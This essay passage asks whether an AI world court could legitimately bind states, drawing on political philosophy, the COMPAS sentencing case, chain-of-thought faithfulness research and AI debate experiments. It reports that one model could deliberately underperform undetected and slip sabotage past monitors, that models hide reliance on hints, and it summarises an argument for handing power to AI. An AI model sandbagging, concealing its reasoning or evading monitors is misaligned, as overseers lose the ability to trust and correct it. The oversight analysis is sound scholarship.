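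The voting rule was the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs and has a procedure for breaking Condorcet cycles, so the three blocs in the river example would get a result unless they were perfectly balanced. But the votes counted at this stage were predictions, so people's real control came from being able to criticise the statement and refuse to endorse it.

The whole project involved more than 5,700 participants. When they compared the machine's statements with those written by a human mediator, they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The researchers found that the revised statements gave weight to criticisms from people in the minority as well as to the majority's opinion. A separate trial of about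 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

A preference of 56 to 44 is fairly modest. The human mediators were other participants whom the researchers paid for good statements, not professionals, so an experienced diplomat might have beaten the machine. The participants could also change their minds freely, whereas B's negotiators have instructions from their government and an industry to protect. The machine only worked with the opinions people gave it and didn't check whether they were true, so it couldn't help find out what B's chips had been doing.

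A system like this might be quite good at the legal half of the compute dispute. The treaty's members could each explain privately what they wanted "single training run" to mean and why, and the system could look for wording they would all sign. B might accept a definition that counted merged models as one run if it applied only to future training, and A might settle for that if the agreement also provided for inspectors. B's government would then be bound by wording it had agreed to, and could show its citizens what it had given up and what it had received in return.

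## Whether better judgment gives a right to decide

Either side can refuse to sign a settlement that a mediator proposes, but a judge's ruling has to bind the side that disagrees with it. Suppose an AI world court were known to decide disputes between states correctly more often than any human court, government or panel of experts. It still wouldn't be obvious that the court had the right to bind anyone. A retired judge may know far more contract law than her neighbours, but she can't order them to bring her their quarrels and then decide who owes what.

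### The case for letting the best judge decide

The argument that the court may bind states is based on the harm to others when a state judges its own conduct badly. If B wrongly decides that it has kept the compute treaty, it endangers A and everybody else, who had no part in the decision. Suppose B gets 30 such questions in 100 wrong and the court would get 10 wrong. Letting B decide then means 20 extra mistakes, most of which would probably harm others. People's right to make their own mistakes is much easier to defend when they bear the consequences themselves. Somebody has to decide whether B broke the treaty, and on this argument it should be whoever will most often be right.

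*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for a far more ambitious version, in which AI systems would make most high-stakes decisions and eventually control the legal system too. It is a personal guest post in Forethought's newsletter, written by a pseudonymous blogger while a visiting scholar there. It argues that AI could be more virtuous than people because engineers can build it to be compassionate and honest, whereas evolution has no moral aim. The post also claims that AI could be much better at hard problems, such as protecting civilisation from weapons that a small group could use, and could decide quickly enough to cope with a period in which technology changes too fast for human institutions.

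The essay also argues from history that nearly every past society treated some group abominably, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. International law has a similar record. In a 1713 treaty, Spain granted Britain the right to supply enslaved Africans to Spain's American colonies, and a court that applied the law of the time perfectly would have enforced the grant. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI that reflects on moral questions and acts on its conclusions, even where most people disagree. A court run by such an AI would bring back the problem of a judge who can set aside the treaty that A and B are relying on.

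One compromise is to let the AI advise and leave the decision to people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that giving an amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players in history, wouldn't improve them. This is correct about accuracy, because if the court is right more often than governments, the government is usually wrong when they disagree. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, and the parties to a case may not. The analogy also leaves out whose game it is, since an amateur playing her own game has the right to refuse Carlsen's help even if she loses as a result.

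The essay answers the complaint that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that citizens already hand decisions to representatives, that children can't vote, and that nobody thinks the public must have a say in which cancer treatments to develop. These examples support its case less than they seem to, because voters can dismiss a representative, children grow up, and patients can refuse a treatment.

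The essay also predicts that nearly all future minds will be digital, and that better decisions might therefore benefit billions of beings for every human who lost political influence. An argument based on numbers that large would justify overruling almost anyone about almost anything, so it doesn't help much in deciding which body should judge B.

Even Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't hand over power yet. There would first need to be strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, and the AI would need real ability in philosophy, stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. The essay also proposes a legal process for people to take power back if the transfer happens early. By this standard, states should try an AI court on something like fishing quotas long before letting it decide whether a country must give up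 its best AI model.

### When a state has reason to obey

Even if obedience would make the world better, that is not obviously a reason for B to take orders from anyone. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, treats authority as a service to the person who obeys. Raz called its central test the normal justification thesis. As Himma explains in a critical article, *Just cause you're smarter than me*, the test holds that an authority is justified to the extent that its subjects are more likely to do what they have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment.

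Suppose that B meets its international obligations in 70 cases out of 100 when it relies on its own judgment, and would meet them in 90 if it obeyed the court. B took on these obligations itself, so they already apply to it. B therefore has a reason to obey the court, even if it doesn't understand the court's reasoning.

If B can't tell which rulings are mistaken, it will do better by obeying all of them than by treating each one as advice. Suppose that every case is a yes-or-no question and that B and the court make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 cases, they will both be right in 63 and both wrong in three. They will disagree in the other 34, and the court will be right in 27 of those. If B obeys only when it agrees, it will be right in 70 cases. If it also obeys in half of the disagreements, picked no better than at random, it will be right in 80. It will be right in 90 only if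 it always obeys. This helps to explain the passage that Himma quotes, in which Raz says that an authority's decision should replace the reasons it depends on. B shouldn't weigh the ruling alongside its own view of the case, because the court has already weighed the reasons.

B could beat 90 if it could recognise the seven cases in which it was right and the court was wrong, and sometimes it could do so. In his earlier book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones and noted that people can spot a clear mistake without redoing all the work. If the court added two runs of 0.86 × 10²⁷ operations and got 17 × 10²⁷, B's lawyers would see the error immediately. A bad reading of "single training run" might do far more harm and be much harder to detect.

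On this view, a court can have authority over one state and not another, or on one subject and not another. A state with excellent maritime lawyers might be right about sea borders 95 times in 100, so it would have no reason to obey a court that was right 90 times, while a small state with two overworked lawyers would have reason to obey it. A court with authority mainly over weak states would be hard to defend as a court of equals.

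The problem is probably less serious than it looks. Powerful governments are likely to overrate their own legal judgment, especially when they stand to gain. If states A and B each follow their own judgment, they will sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same dispute, and the treaty will stop working for both. Even a state that is usually right may therefore have reason to accept a common judge, as long as the others do too.

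### Questions a state should answer for itself

Raz added that better judgment gives a right to decide only when deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A machine might choose better spouses than people do, but most of us would still want to choose our own. Countries face similar decisions, such as whether to keep a monarch or which languages to teach in schools. Even if a court got these right 90 times in 100 and voters only 70, voters would still have good reason to keep making these decisions.

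Whether B kept the compute treaty is a different kind of question, because B made a promise to other states. Its interest in governing itself doesn't give it the right to be the only judge of whether it kept that promise.

It is harder to justify letting the court decide borders. The court might find the correct reading of old maps and treaties, if there is one. But choosing which country to belong to is about as close as politics gets to deciding for oneself. If the people in a disputed region want to be on the other side of the border, a correct reading doesn't show that the court should decide the matter.

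Someone has to decide which disputes the court may hear. The court would presumably do this better than anyone else, since it is assumed to have better judgment in general. But letting it decide would defeat the purpose of Raz's condition, because choosing which decisions to keep for oneself is itself a decision worth keeping. The treaty's members should list the subjects themselves, even if they classify some of them wrongly.

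### What a wiser judge would still lack

Suppose a company in a third country built a system exactly as good as the court and published its own ruling on B's training runs. B would meet its obligations just as often by obeying the company as by obeying the court, but it would be very odd if the company therefore had a right to give B orders. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test is inadequate for judging the legitimacy of political authorities, and cases like this one make that argument attractive. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly thinks that the soundness of democracy's decisions can't completely explain its authority.

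Raz discussed a version of this objection, which holds that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. He considered whether consent or membership of a community could create that bond. An AI world court would have to rely mostly on consent, because few people belong to a world community in the way they belong to a country.

Treating the company's accuracy as a right to command is an example of what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy". As Rost reports the idea, superior knowledge doesn't automatically confer authority, even when the expert demonstrably produces better results. Estlund's objection is that the argument is missing a step, which somebody may be able to supply. If B signed a treaty that names the court, B's agreement distinguishes the court from the company. The court's accuracy still matters because it gives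 B a good reason to sign.

Some older objections to rule by the wise fail if the ruler is in fact wiser. The American political scientist Robert Dahl criticised what he called guardianship, the idea that a class of people with superior knowledge should govern. In Rost's summary, Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could practically have, and that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, but that would not guarantee its virtue, and assuming that the system is aligned means assuming much of what Dahl would have disputed.

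Hélène Landemore's defence of democracy also loses its force here. She argues that groups of people who think differently from one another make better decisions than individual experts, however capable. But a court that outperforms every human body also outperforms those groups. Rost notes that her argument assumes minds of broadly the same kind.

Estlund's objection still applies, because it never depended on doubting the expert. Rost's objection, drawn from the American political philosopher John Rawls, also still applies. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that the justifications for using that power must be accessible to them. A court could be right every time and still fail to meet this standard if nobody could follow its real reasons. How serious the failure is depends on whether the reasoning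 is hidden or beyond human understanding.

Rawls wrote the principle for citizens of one liberal democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he required less between countries, where the terms must be acceptable to whole peoples, some of them not liberal. A court that rules between A and B could meet this standard more easily, although somebody in B would still have to be able to follow the ruling.

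Rost adds an objection based on the work of Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate law has to come from discussion among free and equal citizens. A superintelligence isn't one of those citizens. The objection is much stronger against an AI that makes law than against one that applies it. If the treaty's members debated what "single training run" means and wrote the definition themselves, the court would be applying words that came from the kind of discussion Habermas required.

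The political philosopher Thomas Christiano grounds authority in public equality, which means institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Rost thinks people much less capable than the system might be unable to tell whether it was treating them as equals, even if it was. Rerunning the case with the names of A and B swapped would reveal a simple preference for one country, but it wouldn't reveal that the court had given too little weight to something that mattered only to B.

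Christiano's view also favours a court that states are free not to join. Lefkowitz (2016) explains in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that on this view an international law is illegitimate if everyone had an equal vote on it but some had far more at stake. Unequal stakes are less of a problem when states can choose which agreements to enter. A country whose whole economy depended on training AI models could refuse to join the compute treaty, but it would be bound by the decisions of a world parliament in which countries with no AI industry outvoted it.

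### Power in the right hands

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, applies this kind of argument to AI in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). He asks three questions of anyone who uses power over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and who they are to use it. He thinks researchers who try to align AI with human interests have dealt only with the first.

Lazar's example of the "who" comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when phones could help trace the contacts of infected people. Apple and Google developed a system that protected privacy but couldn't supply information to human contact tracers. Lazar objects that even if the companies weighed privacy against public health correctly, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

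The "how" covers standards that lawyers would recognise. Those in power should treat like cases alike, let people understand and contest decisions, and face review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct. An AI world court could be excellent at treating like cases alike but would have more trouble meeting the other standards.

Lazar thinks it extremely unlikely that an AI system could be a justified authority, even if researchers had solved the technical problems, including alignment. He doubts that people governed by such a system would be collectively governing themselves, or that a society that hands important decisions to computer models is really a society of equals. He adds that nobody can predict precisely how the models will behave, which puts everyone's freedom at risk. He thinks researchers should aim to prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI, since aligning it wouldn't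 give it authority. He compares deploying it to handing power to a benevolent but capricious dictator.

That comparison depends partly on the word "capricious", which doesn't fit a court that is reliably right. His points about self-government and equality don't depend on mistakes, so they still apply, but how strongly depends on how much the court controls. Lazar measures power by its degree (how much it can do to someone), its scope (how much of their life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people are under it). A court for the compute treaty would have a narrow scope, but within it the court could do a great deal to B, and a single system would hold the power to judge every member.

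Lazar leaves more room for AI in government in *Lecture I* (2024), where he argues that governing through algorithms can be acceptable if the ends are justified, the procedures are legitimate and the people governing have the authority to do so. The treaty's members might therefore say that they hold the power and the court is only their instrument.

Lazar's own definition of power makes this difficult. In *Automatic Authorities*, he says that a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted differently, and isn't under someone else's effective control. No one controls an independent judge while it decides a case, so the court would have the power over B, not the members.

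B's people would also have to be able to tell that the court had genuine authority. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, calls this a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that whoever governs them does so legitimately and with proper authority. A ratified treaty that anyone could read would help. But he thinks those in power can meet the requirement only if they can explain their decisions, so the court would also have to give reasons for its rulings.

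### A standard that asks less than democracy

Hardly any international institution would pass the tests that people apply to a democratic government, but few people conclude that all these institutions should close. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Criminal Court. They define legitimacy as a right to rule, which means that an institution is morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to comply. The people its rules apply to have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. Similarly, someone who has agreed to a club's rules has a reason to follow one she thinks is silly.

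They argue against demanding full justice from institutions. Countries disagree so deeply about what justice requires that they could never support the same institution if each held out for its own ideal. Progress towards justice also needs institutions that work, so refusing to support imperfect ones would be self-defeating.

They don't think state consent alone is enough either, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse the people they consent for. *The politics of legitimacy (2010)*, a critical analysis of their standard, describes a growing gap between the power of international institutions and a justification that rests only on state consent.

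Buchanan and Keohane therefore combine several requirements. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must respect basic human rights, provide benefits that states couldn't get from a feasible alternative, and keep to its own procedures and stated goals. It also needs what they call epistemic virtues, which let outsiders get reliable information about the institution, criticise it and help to revise its goals.

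An AI world court for the compute treaty could do fairly well on much of this. Democracies could join it and later withdraw, and its narrow mandate would give it few opportunities to violate human rights. Its advantage over the alternatives might be smaller than it first appears, because the main alternative is a panel of human judges who use the same AI as an adviser. If the court decided 90 cases in 100 correctly and the panel decided 87, states might reasonably accept the three extra errors to keep judges they can question and whose reasons they can understand.

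The epistemic virtues would be the hardest to achieve. Outside critics can discover that a trade body has ignored evidence or favoured an industry because they can do much the same work as its staff. They might not be able to do the work of a superintelligence, so they could miss such faults even if the court published everything it had.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard is meant for institutions that don't try to monopolise force and that need the consent of states for their major actions. They contrast these with states, whose legitimacy people usually take to include a right to coerce. An enforcing court with a switch in B's data centre would be coercing B, so meeting this easier standard wouldn't be enough to make it legitimate. An advisory court, or a binding one that leaves compliance to governments, is much closer to the institutions they describe.

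The standard is also provisional. Buchanan and Keohane offer it "for the time being" because global institutions are new and people's views about their proper goals are still changing. Keohane later adapted it for places that have neither strong government nor a genuine democratic public, which describes the world as a whole fairly well. An unchanged AI court could meet the standard in one decade and fail it in the next if the gap between the court and its critics widened.

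### Rost's six tests

Rost sets a stricter standard and reaches a harsher verdict. A proposal must pass all six of his tests, which he draws from political theory and AI safety research. He applies each test first to an existing arrangement and then to a superintelligence with a limited governing role.

| Test | What it asks | Existing arrangement | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
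| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible claim to political authority? | COMPAS risk scores in American sentencing | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Central banks | Fails for now; technical progress could help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The dictators of the Roman Republic | Unsolved for now; classification disputed |
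| Non-domination | Do people control its power to interfere with them? | The European Commission | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' review of draft EU laws | Structural failure; better design could help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of the system cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Structural failure; better design could help |

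Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and would appear in any version of the arrangement he defines. Designers know roughly how to approach two of the four failures. Several AI systems that check one another would be more resilient than one, and an independent body could police the limits of the mandate.

He thinks legitimacy and non-domination require philosophical work that nobody has done. Philosophers would have to say what a justification is when the people it is meant for can't follow it, and what it means to contest the decisions of something that radically outperforms everyone who might contest them.

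An AI court that failed one of these tests would also tend to fail the others. A human institution can be weak on one test and still pass the others, like the secretive central bank that has to answer to a well-informed committee. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on overseers who can form their own view of the institution's work. If the members of the compute treaty can't tell whether a ruling is right, they can't assess the court's reasons, ask it good questions or know when to challenge it.

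These verdicts may not fully apply to an AI world court. Subsidiarity should be easier for a court to satisfy, since no lower level of government could settle a dispute between two states, though the court's mandate might still grow. Resilience fails largely because Rost's definition includes only one system. He also accepts that the legitimacy failure would become an engineering problem if the system's reasoning were hidden rather than incomprehensible. Non-domination is therefore the hardest of the four requirements for a court's designers to meet.

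Rost concedes that existing institutions don't satisfy all six tests perfectly, so a proposal could fall short of his standard and still be no worse than bodies that people accept. The superintelligence differs because the usual remedies, such as replacing officials or tightening a mandate, don't close a gap in ability.

### Whether the yardstick decides the result

Rost took his tests largely from democratic and republican theory, where it matters that citizens can follow the reasons they are given and contest their rulers. A system that by definition exceeds everyone's understanding seems bound to fail such tests, so one might say that his choice of tests settled the question.

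Rost raises this objection and gives two replies. First, he argues that rigged tests would have failed existing institutions in the same way, whereas his give varied results. Central banks largely pass on accountability. The sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy, because its maker kept the method as a trade secret. The Roman dictatorship worked when Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned, but emergency powers in later states have tended to expand and persist.

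This reply doesn't go far enough, because all of his comparison cases involve people, or simple software that people could understand if its owner disclosed it. The varied results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superhuman one could pass. In the same way, a maximum height for a children's slide can admit some children and turn away others while excluding every adult.

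Rost's other reply is better. He admits the democratic commitments and asks whether each failure counts against the AI or exposes a gap in the theory. The system's failure on public reason, for instance, shows that the theory had always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. The verdict is therefore conditional, and someone who doesn't think citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a decision need not accept it. Rost says that such a person would instead have to provide another basis for legitimacy, such as results alone, some protection against arbitrary power that doesn't depend on people contesting it, and a way to prevent the failures from occurring together.

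Rost declares a competing interest, since he heads an organisation that studies the subject, and he reports no funding for the paper. Such an organisation benefits if people regard the problem as serious and unsolved, which is roughly what he concludes. But he states his premises openly enough that readers can disagree with his argument without guessing at his motives.

The outcome-based case rejects democratic standards but still faces the difficulty. Rost considers it the strongest defence of AI government and thinks the service conception offers the most promising route to legitimacy. But B can rely on that route only if it can judge the court's record for itself. A superintelligent court might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It might also foresee and influence the measures people would use to judge it. B could not then independently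 know whether obedience had raised its score from 70 to 90 or lowered it to 60.

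## Whether people could check the court's reasons and record

B's government needs some evidence that the court's judgment is better than its own. It could read the court's reasons and check whether they are sound, or count how often the court's rulings turn out to be right.

### What published reasons are for

The Statute of the International Court of Justice requires every judgment to state its reasons, and national courts have similar rules. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that a judge misuses the power to sentence by acting "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process".

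Reasons let the losing side see that the judge applied the law. If the court told B only that it had lost, B couldn't tell whether the court had disbelieved its account of the chips or had believed it and counted the two runs as one. Another member planning to merge two models would need to know this too. B also needs the reasons to challenge the ruling, since it can't point out an error in a calculation it has never seen.

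People also accept defeat more readily when they can follow the explanation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* bases this point on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler. It suggests that where nobody can explain each decision in full, an institution could instead publish stable principles, send short letters in plain language and let people contest the result. This might work for an office that makes thousands of small decisions, but it would work less well for B, which would doubt that the letter gave the real grounds for the ruling.

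These purposes don't all require the same kind of reasons. A state planning its next training run can rely on any reasons that let it predict the next ruling, even if the court reached the last one some other way. But if B suspects favouritism, it wants to know what actually decided the case.

### Secret reasons and incomprehensible ones

COMPAS, the software in *Loomis*, was secret but simple. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when he refused him probation. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the score because the developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret.

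The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could see his scores and check a list of 21 questions and answers behind them, such as how often he had gone back into custody while on parole. He still couldn't learn how the program weighed the answers. The court let the method stay secret, but it required warnings to judges about that secrecy and about studies questioning whether COMPAS rated too many minority offenders as high risk.

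Outsiders then showed that the secret program had little advantage in accuracy over a simple formula. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a formula with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137. The two were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The developer replied, in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, that its risk score doesn't use most of the 137. If that is right, the program was even simpler than its critics thought. A replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found accuracy of 65 per cent for COMPAS and 68 per cent for a basic statistical model.

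The secrecy still did harm. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) partly reconstructed COMPAS and found that it didn't seem to use age as its developer had described. The news organisation ProPublica had made the same mistaken assumption about age when it accused COMPAS of racial bias. Publishing the formula would have settled how COMPAS used age.

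Rost calls this kind of problem opacity and thinks engineers may solve it for AI with better tools for looking inside models. Incomprehensible reasoning is a different problem because people couldn't follow it even with full access. A 200-page judgment is difficult but not incomprehensible, since a diligent reader can follow it. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because a system limited to steps people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth appointing.

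That seems too strong for a court, because some of its advantage would come from reading more than people can. Suppose B hands over ten million pages of logs. No human judge could read them all, but an engineer could read any one page and the court's note on it, so people could check the work by sampling. Rost's worry applies when people can't understand an individual step, for example if the court inferred a hidden training run from a pattern in electricity use that no engineer could describe. The treaty could let the court use such a finding only as grounds for sending inspectors. The court would then get some cases wrong that it could have got right, but that may be acceptable.

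### A justification that isn't the reasoning

A court whose reasoning people couldn't follow might still give a justification they could check. For example, a computer may find the factors of 8,633 by a method you have never heard of, but once it gives you 89 and 97, you can multiply them to check the answer.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calls this "verifiability without transparency". In its model, an AI system makes a claim, and a person repeatedly picks some detail to check. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the system answers.

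If that chance is one half and the person makes no mistakes, a false claim will survive five checks about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But people make mistakes, and if the person carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, a true claim might pass all five only about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵). Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

This method might work for the claim that B's chips performed more than 10²⁷ operations, because inspectors could pick log entries at random and compare them with electricity records. But Zhang and colleagues limit their model to statements that are definitely true or false. It isn't clear that "two merged runs count as one" is such a statement, and random checks wouldn't expose a bad reading of the treaty.

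A legal justification also rules out less than a proof does. Once you have multiplied 89 by 97, you know that no other answer is right. But there can be a good legal opinion in favour of each state in a dispute, and a superintelligence could presumably write both. The losing state would therefore learn little from finding the court's opinion persuasive. States could test for this by asking the system for its best opinion on each side and giving both to lawyers who didn't know the ruling. If the lawyers couldn't tell which was stronger, the published opinion would be weak evidence that the court was right.

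Human judges don't always reveal their real reasons either. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the defendant's character affected the judges' decisions but never appeared in their written reasons. It would be unfair to expect an AI judge to disclose all its reasons when human judges don't. But we know to look for the things that tend to sway human judges, such as nationality, career and sympathy, and we would have much less idea what to look for in a superintelligence.

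### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. An AI court could publish this text, whereas judges at The Hague deliberate in secret. The chain of thought would be very useful to B if it were faithful, meaning that it reflected what actually produced the answer.

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint that points to one answer, seeing whether the model switches to that answer, and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models disclosed relying on such hints less than 20 per cent of the time. In a court, the hint might be a sentence in the file noting that a powerful ally supports A. The ruling could depend on that sentence while the written reasons discussed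 only the ordinary meaning of words.

A model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful even when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models can answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The paper also describes models whose actions nobody could predict from their stated reasoning, even though that reasoning contained no false explanation. That would be a serious fault in a court, because states that are not party to a case need the court's reasons to work out what they may do.

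Some results are more encouraging. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers removed steps from the written reasoning of 16 models to see whether their answers changed. For most general-purpose models they rarely did, so the answers depended little on the written steps. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason, removing a step changed the answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, and 24 per cent of the time on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

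*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it, and other evidence that larger models may be less faithful. This is a problem for an AI world court because a case that is hard for us may be easy for a superintelligence. It could decide the compute case without writing anything and compose the reasons afterwards. Testing it on other kinds of case might not help much, since faithfulness varies with the task as well as the model (*Lie to Me*, 2026).

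Greater ability has already made one leading model harder to check. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed OpenAI document that calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

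OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety and security limits less often than Sol. So by the company's account, Astra behaves better but is harder to check. If an AI court changed in the same way, B would have to take the builder's word that it had improved.

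The reasoning of the next models may be even harder to read. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which runs information through the same parts of the network several times, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. States could write such a standard into the court's treaty, requiring the court's builders to use a design whose reasoning people can read, even if another design would be more accurate.

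### Making AI systems argue with each other

If people can't check a superintelligence's reasoning themselves, another AI system might help. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In an AI world court, one system could defend a draft ruling, another could attack it, and a human panel could decide whether the ruling was sound.

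Carro, Mester and colleagues report the newest large test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). They arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single system argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

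Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the debate corrected some misconceptions but did not make the judges reliable. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 also did better, at 75 per cent, but they made up only about 28 per cent of the sample.

Debate was less dependable when the judges were AI models weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three AI judges discuss the case after the debate. When all three were copies of one model, an outnumbered judge changed its answer 26 per cent of the time if it was right, but only 18 per cent of the time if it was wrong. With different models on the panel, these rates were roughly reversed. States that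 wanted AI systems to review the court would therefore do better to use models from several developers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate works better when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the criticism instead of treating it as testimony. A single critique gave most of the benefit. Those tests used code and logic problems, which a computer can mark. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two systems worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing against each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average, though two stronger judges did slightly worse.

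Giving one AI system a reason to find faults in the other's work seems safer than having the two co-operate, at least when the ruling matters a great deal. Co-operation might look better because any human panel would be a weaker judge than a superintelligence, but two systems with the same training could agree on the same mistake, and the panel would then hear nothing against it.

Debate also works better when there is something to check. In the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In the compute treaty case, the hidden text would be B's logs. One system could quote an entry, the other could quote the next entry to show that the first was misleading, and the panel could look up both. The panel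 would have nothing to look up in a debate about what the treaty's drafters should have meant.

### Counting correct rulings

Most airline passengers couldn't check an engine, but they fly because planes hardly ever crash. States might likewise trust the court because of its record, without understanding its reasons. Under the service conception, a good enough record could even give B a reason to obey.

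It would take a long time to build that record. Suppose human judges are known to be right 90 per cent of the time, and the AI court is really right 95 per cent of the time. The states want no more than a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a court with 90 per cent accuracy is better than that. They also want an 80 per cent chance of recognising a court with 95 per cent accuracy. In the normal approximation, which treats the number of correct rulings as following a bell curve, these two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842. The number of cases needed is

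n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]²

The square roots, 0.300 and 0.218, measure how much each court's results would vary by chance. They make the numerator about 0.677. Dividing by 0.05 gives 13.54, and squaring that gives about 183 cases. To pass, the court would have to get about 172 of them right.

The International Court of Justice in The Hague decides very few cases. It reported two judgments and one advisory opinion for the year to July 2024 (International Court of Justice, 2024). It had delivered four judgments in the year to July 2023, which it described as "an extremely high level of activity", and the United Nations also counts four for the calendar year 2024. At four judgments a year, 183 cases would take about 46 years, and at two a year they would take more than 90. Engineers would have replaced the AI system many times by then, and the record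 of an old version may not apply to a new one.

An AI court could avoid the shortage by deciding old or invented cases, perhaps all 183 in an afternoon. But disputed questions of law have no answer key, so expert lawyers would probably have to mark the decisions, and they make mistakes too. If the lawyers were right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent of the court's, a court with 95 per cent accuracy would appear to score 86 per cent on yes-or-no questions, and one with 90 per cent accuracy would appear to score 82 per cent. Telling the two courts apart would then take about 530 cases. A system that had learned to predict the lawyers' opinions, including their mistakes, would score 100 per cent, higher than the 90 per cent a perfect court would score.

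Nobody could be sure what would have happened without the court's rulings. The problem is worse in law because rulings help set the standard people use to judge them. Once the court has held that merged runs count as one, governments will plan around that reading and lawyers will teach it. Twenty years later, an expert who reviews the ruling will probably call it correct, even if the drafters meant something else.

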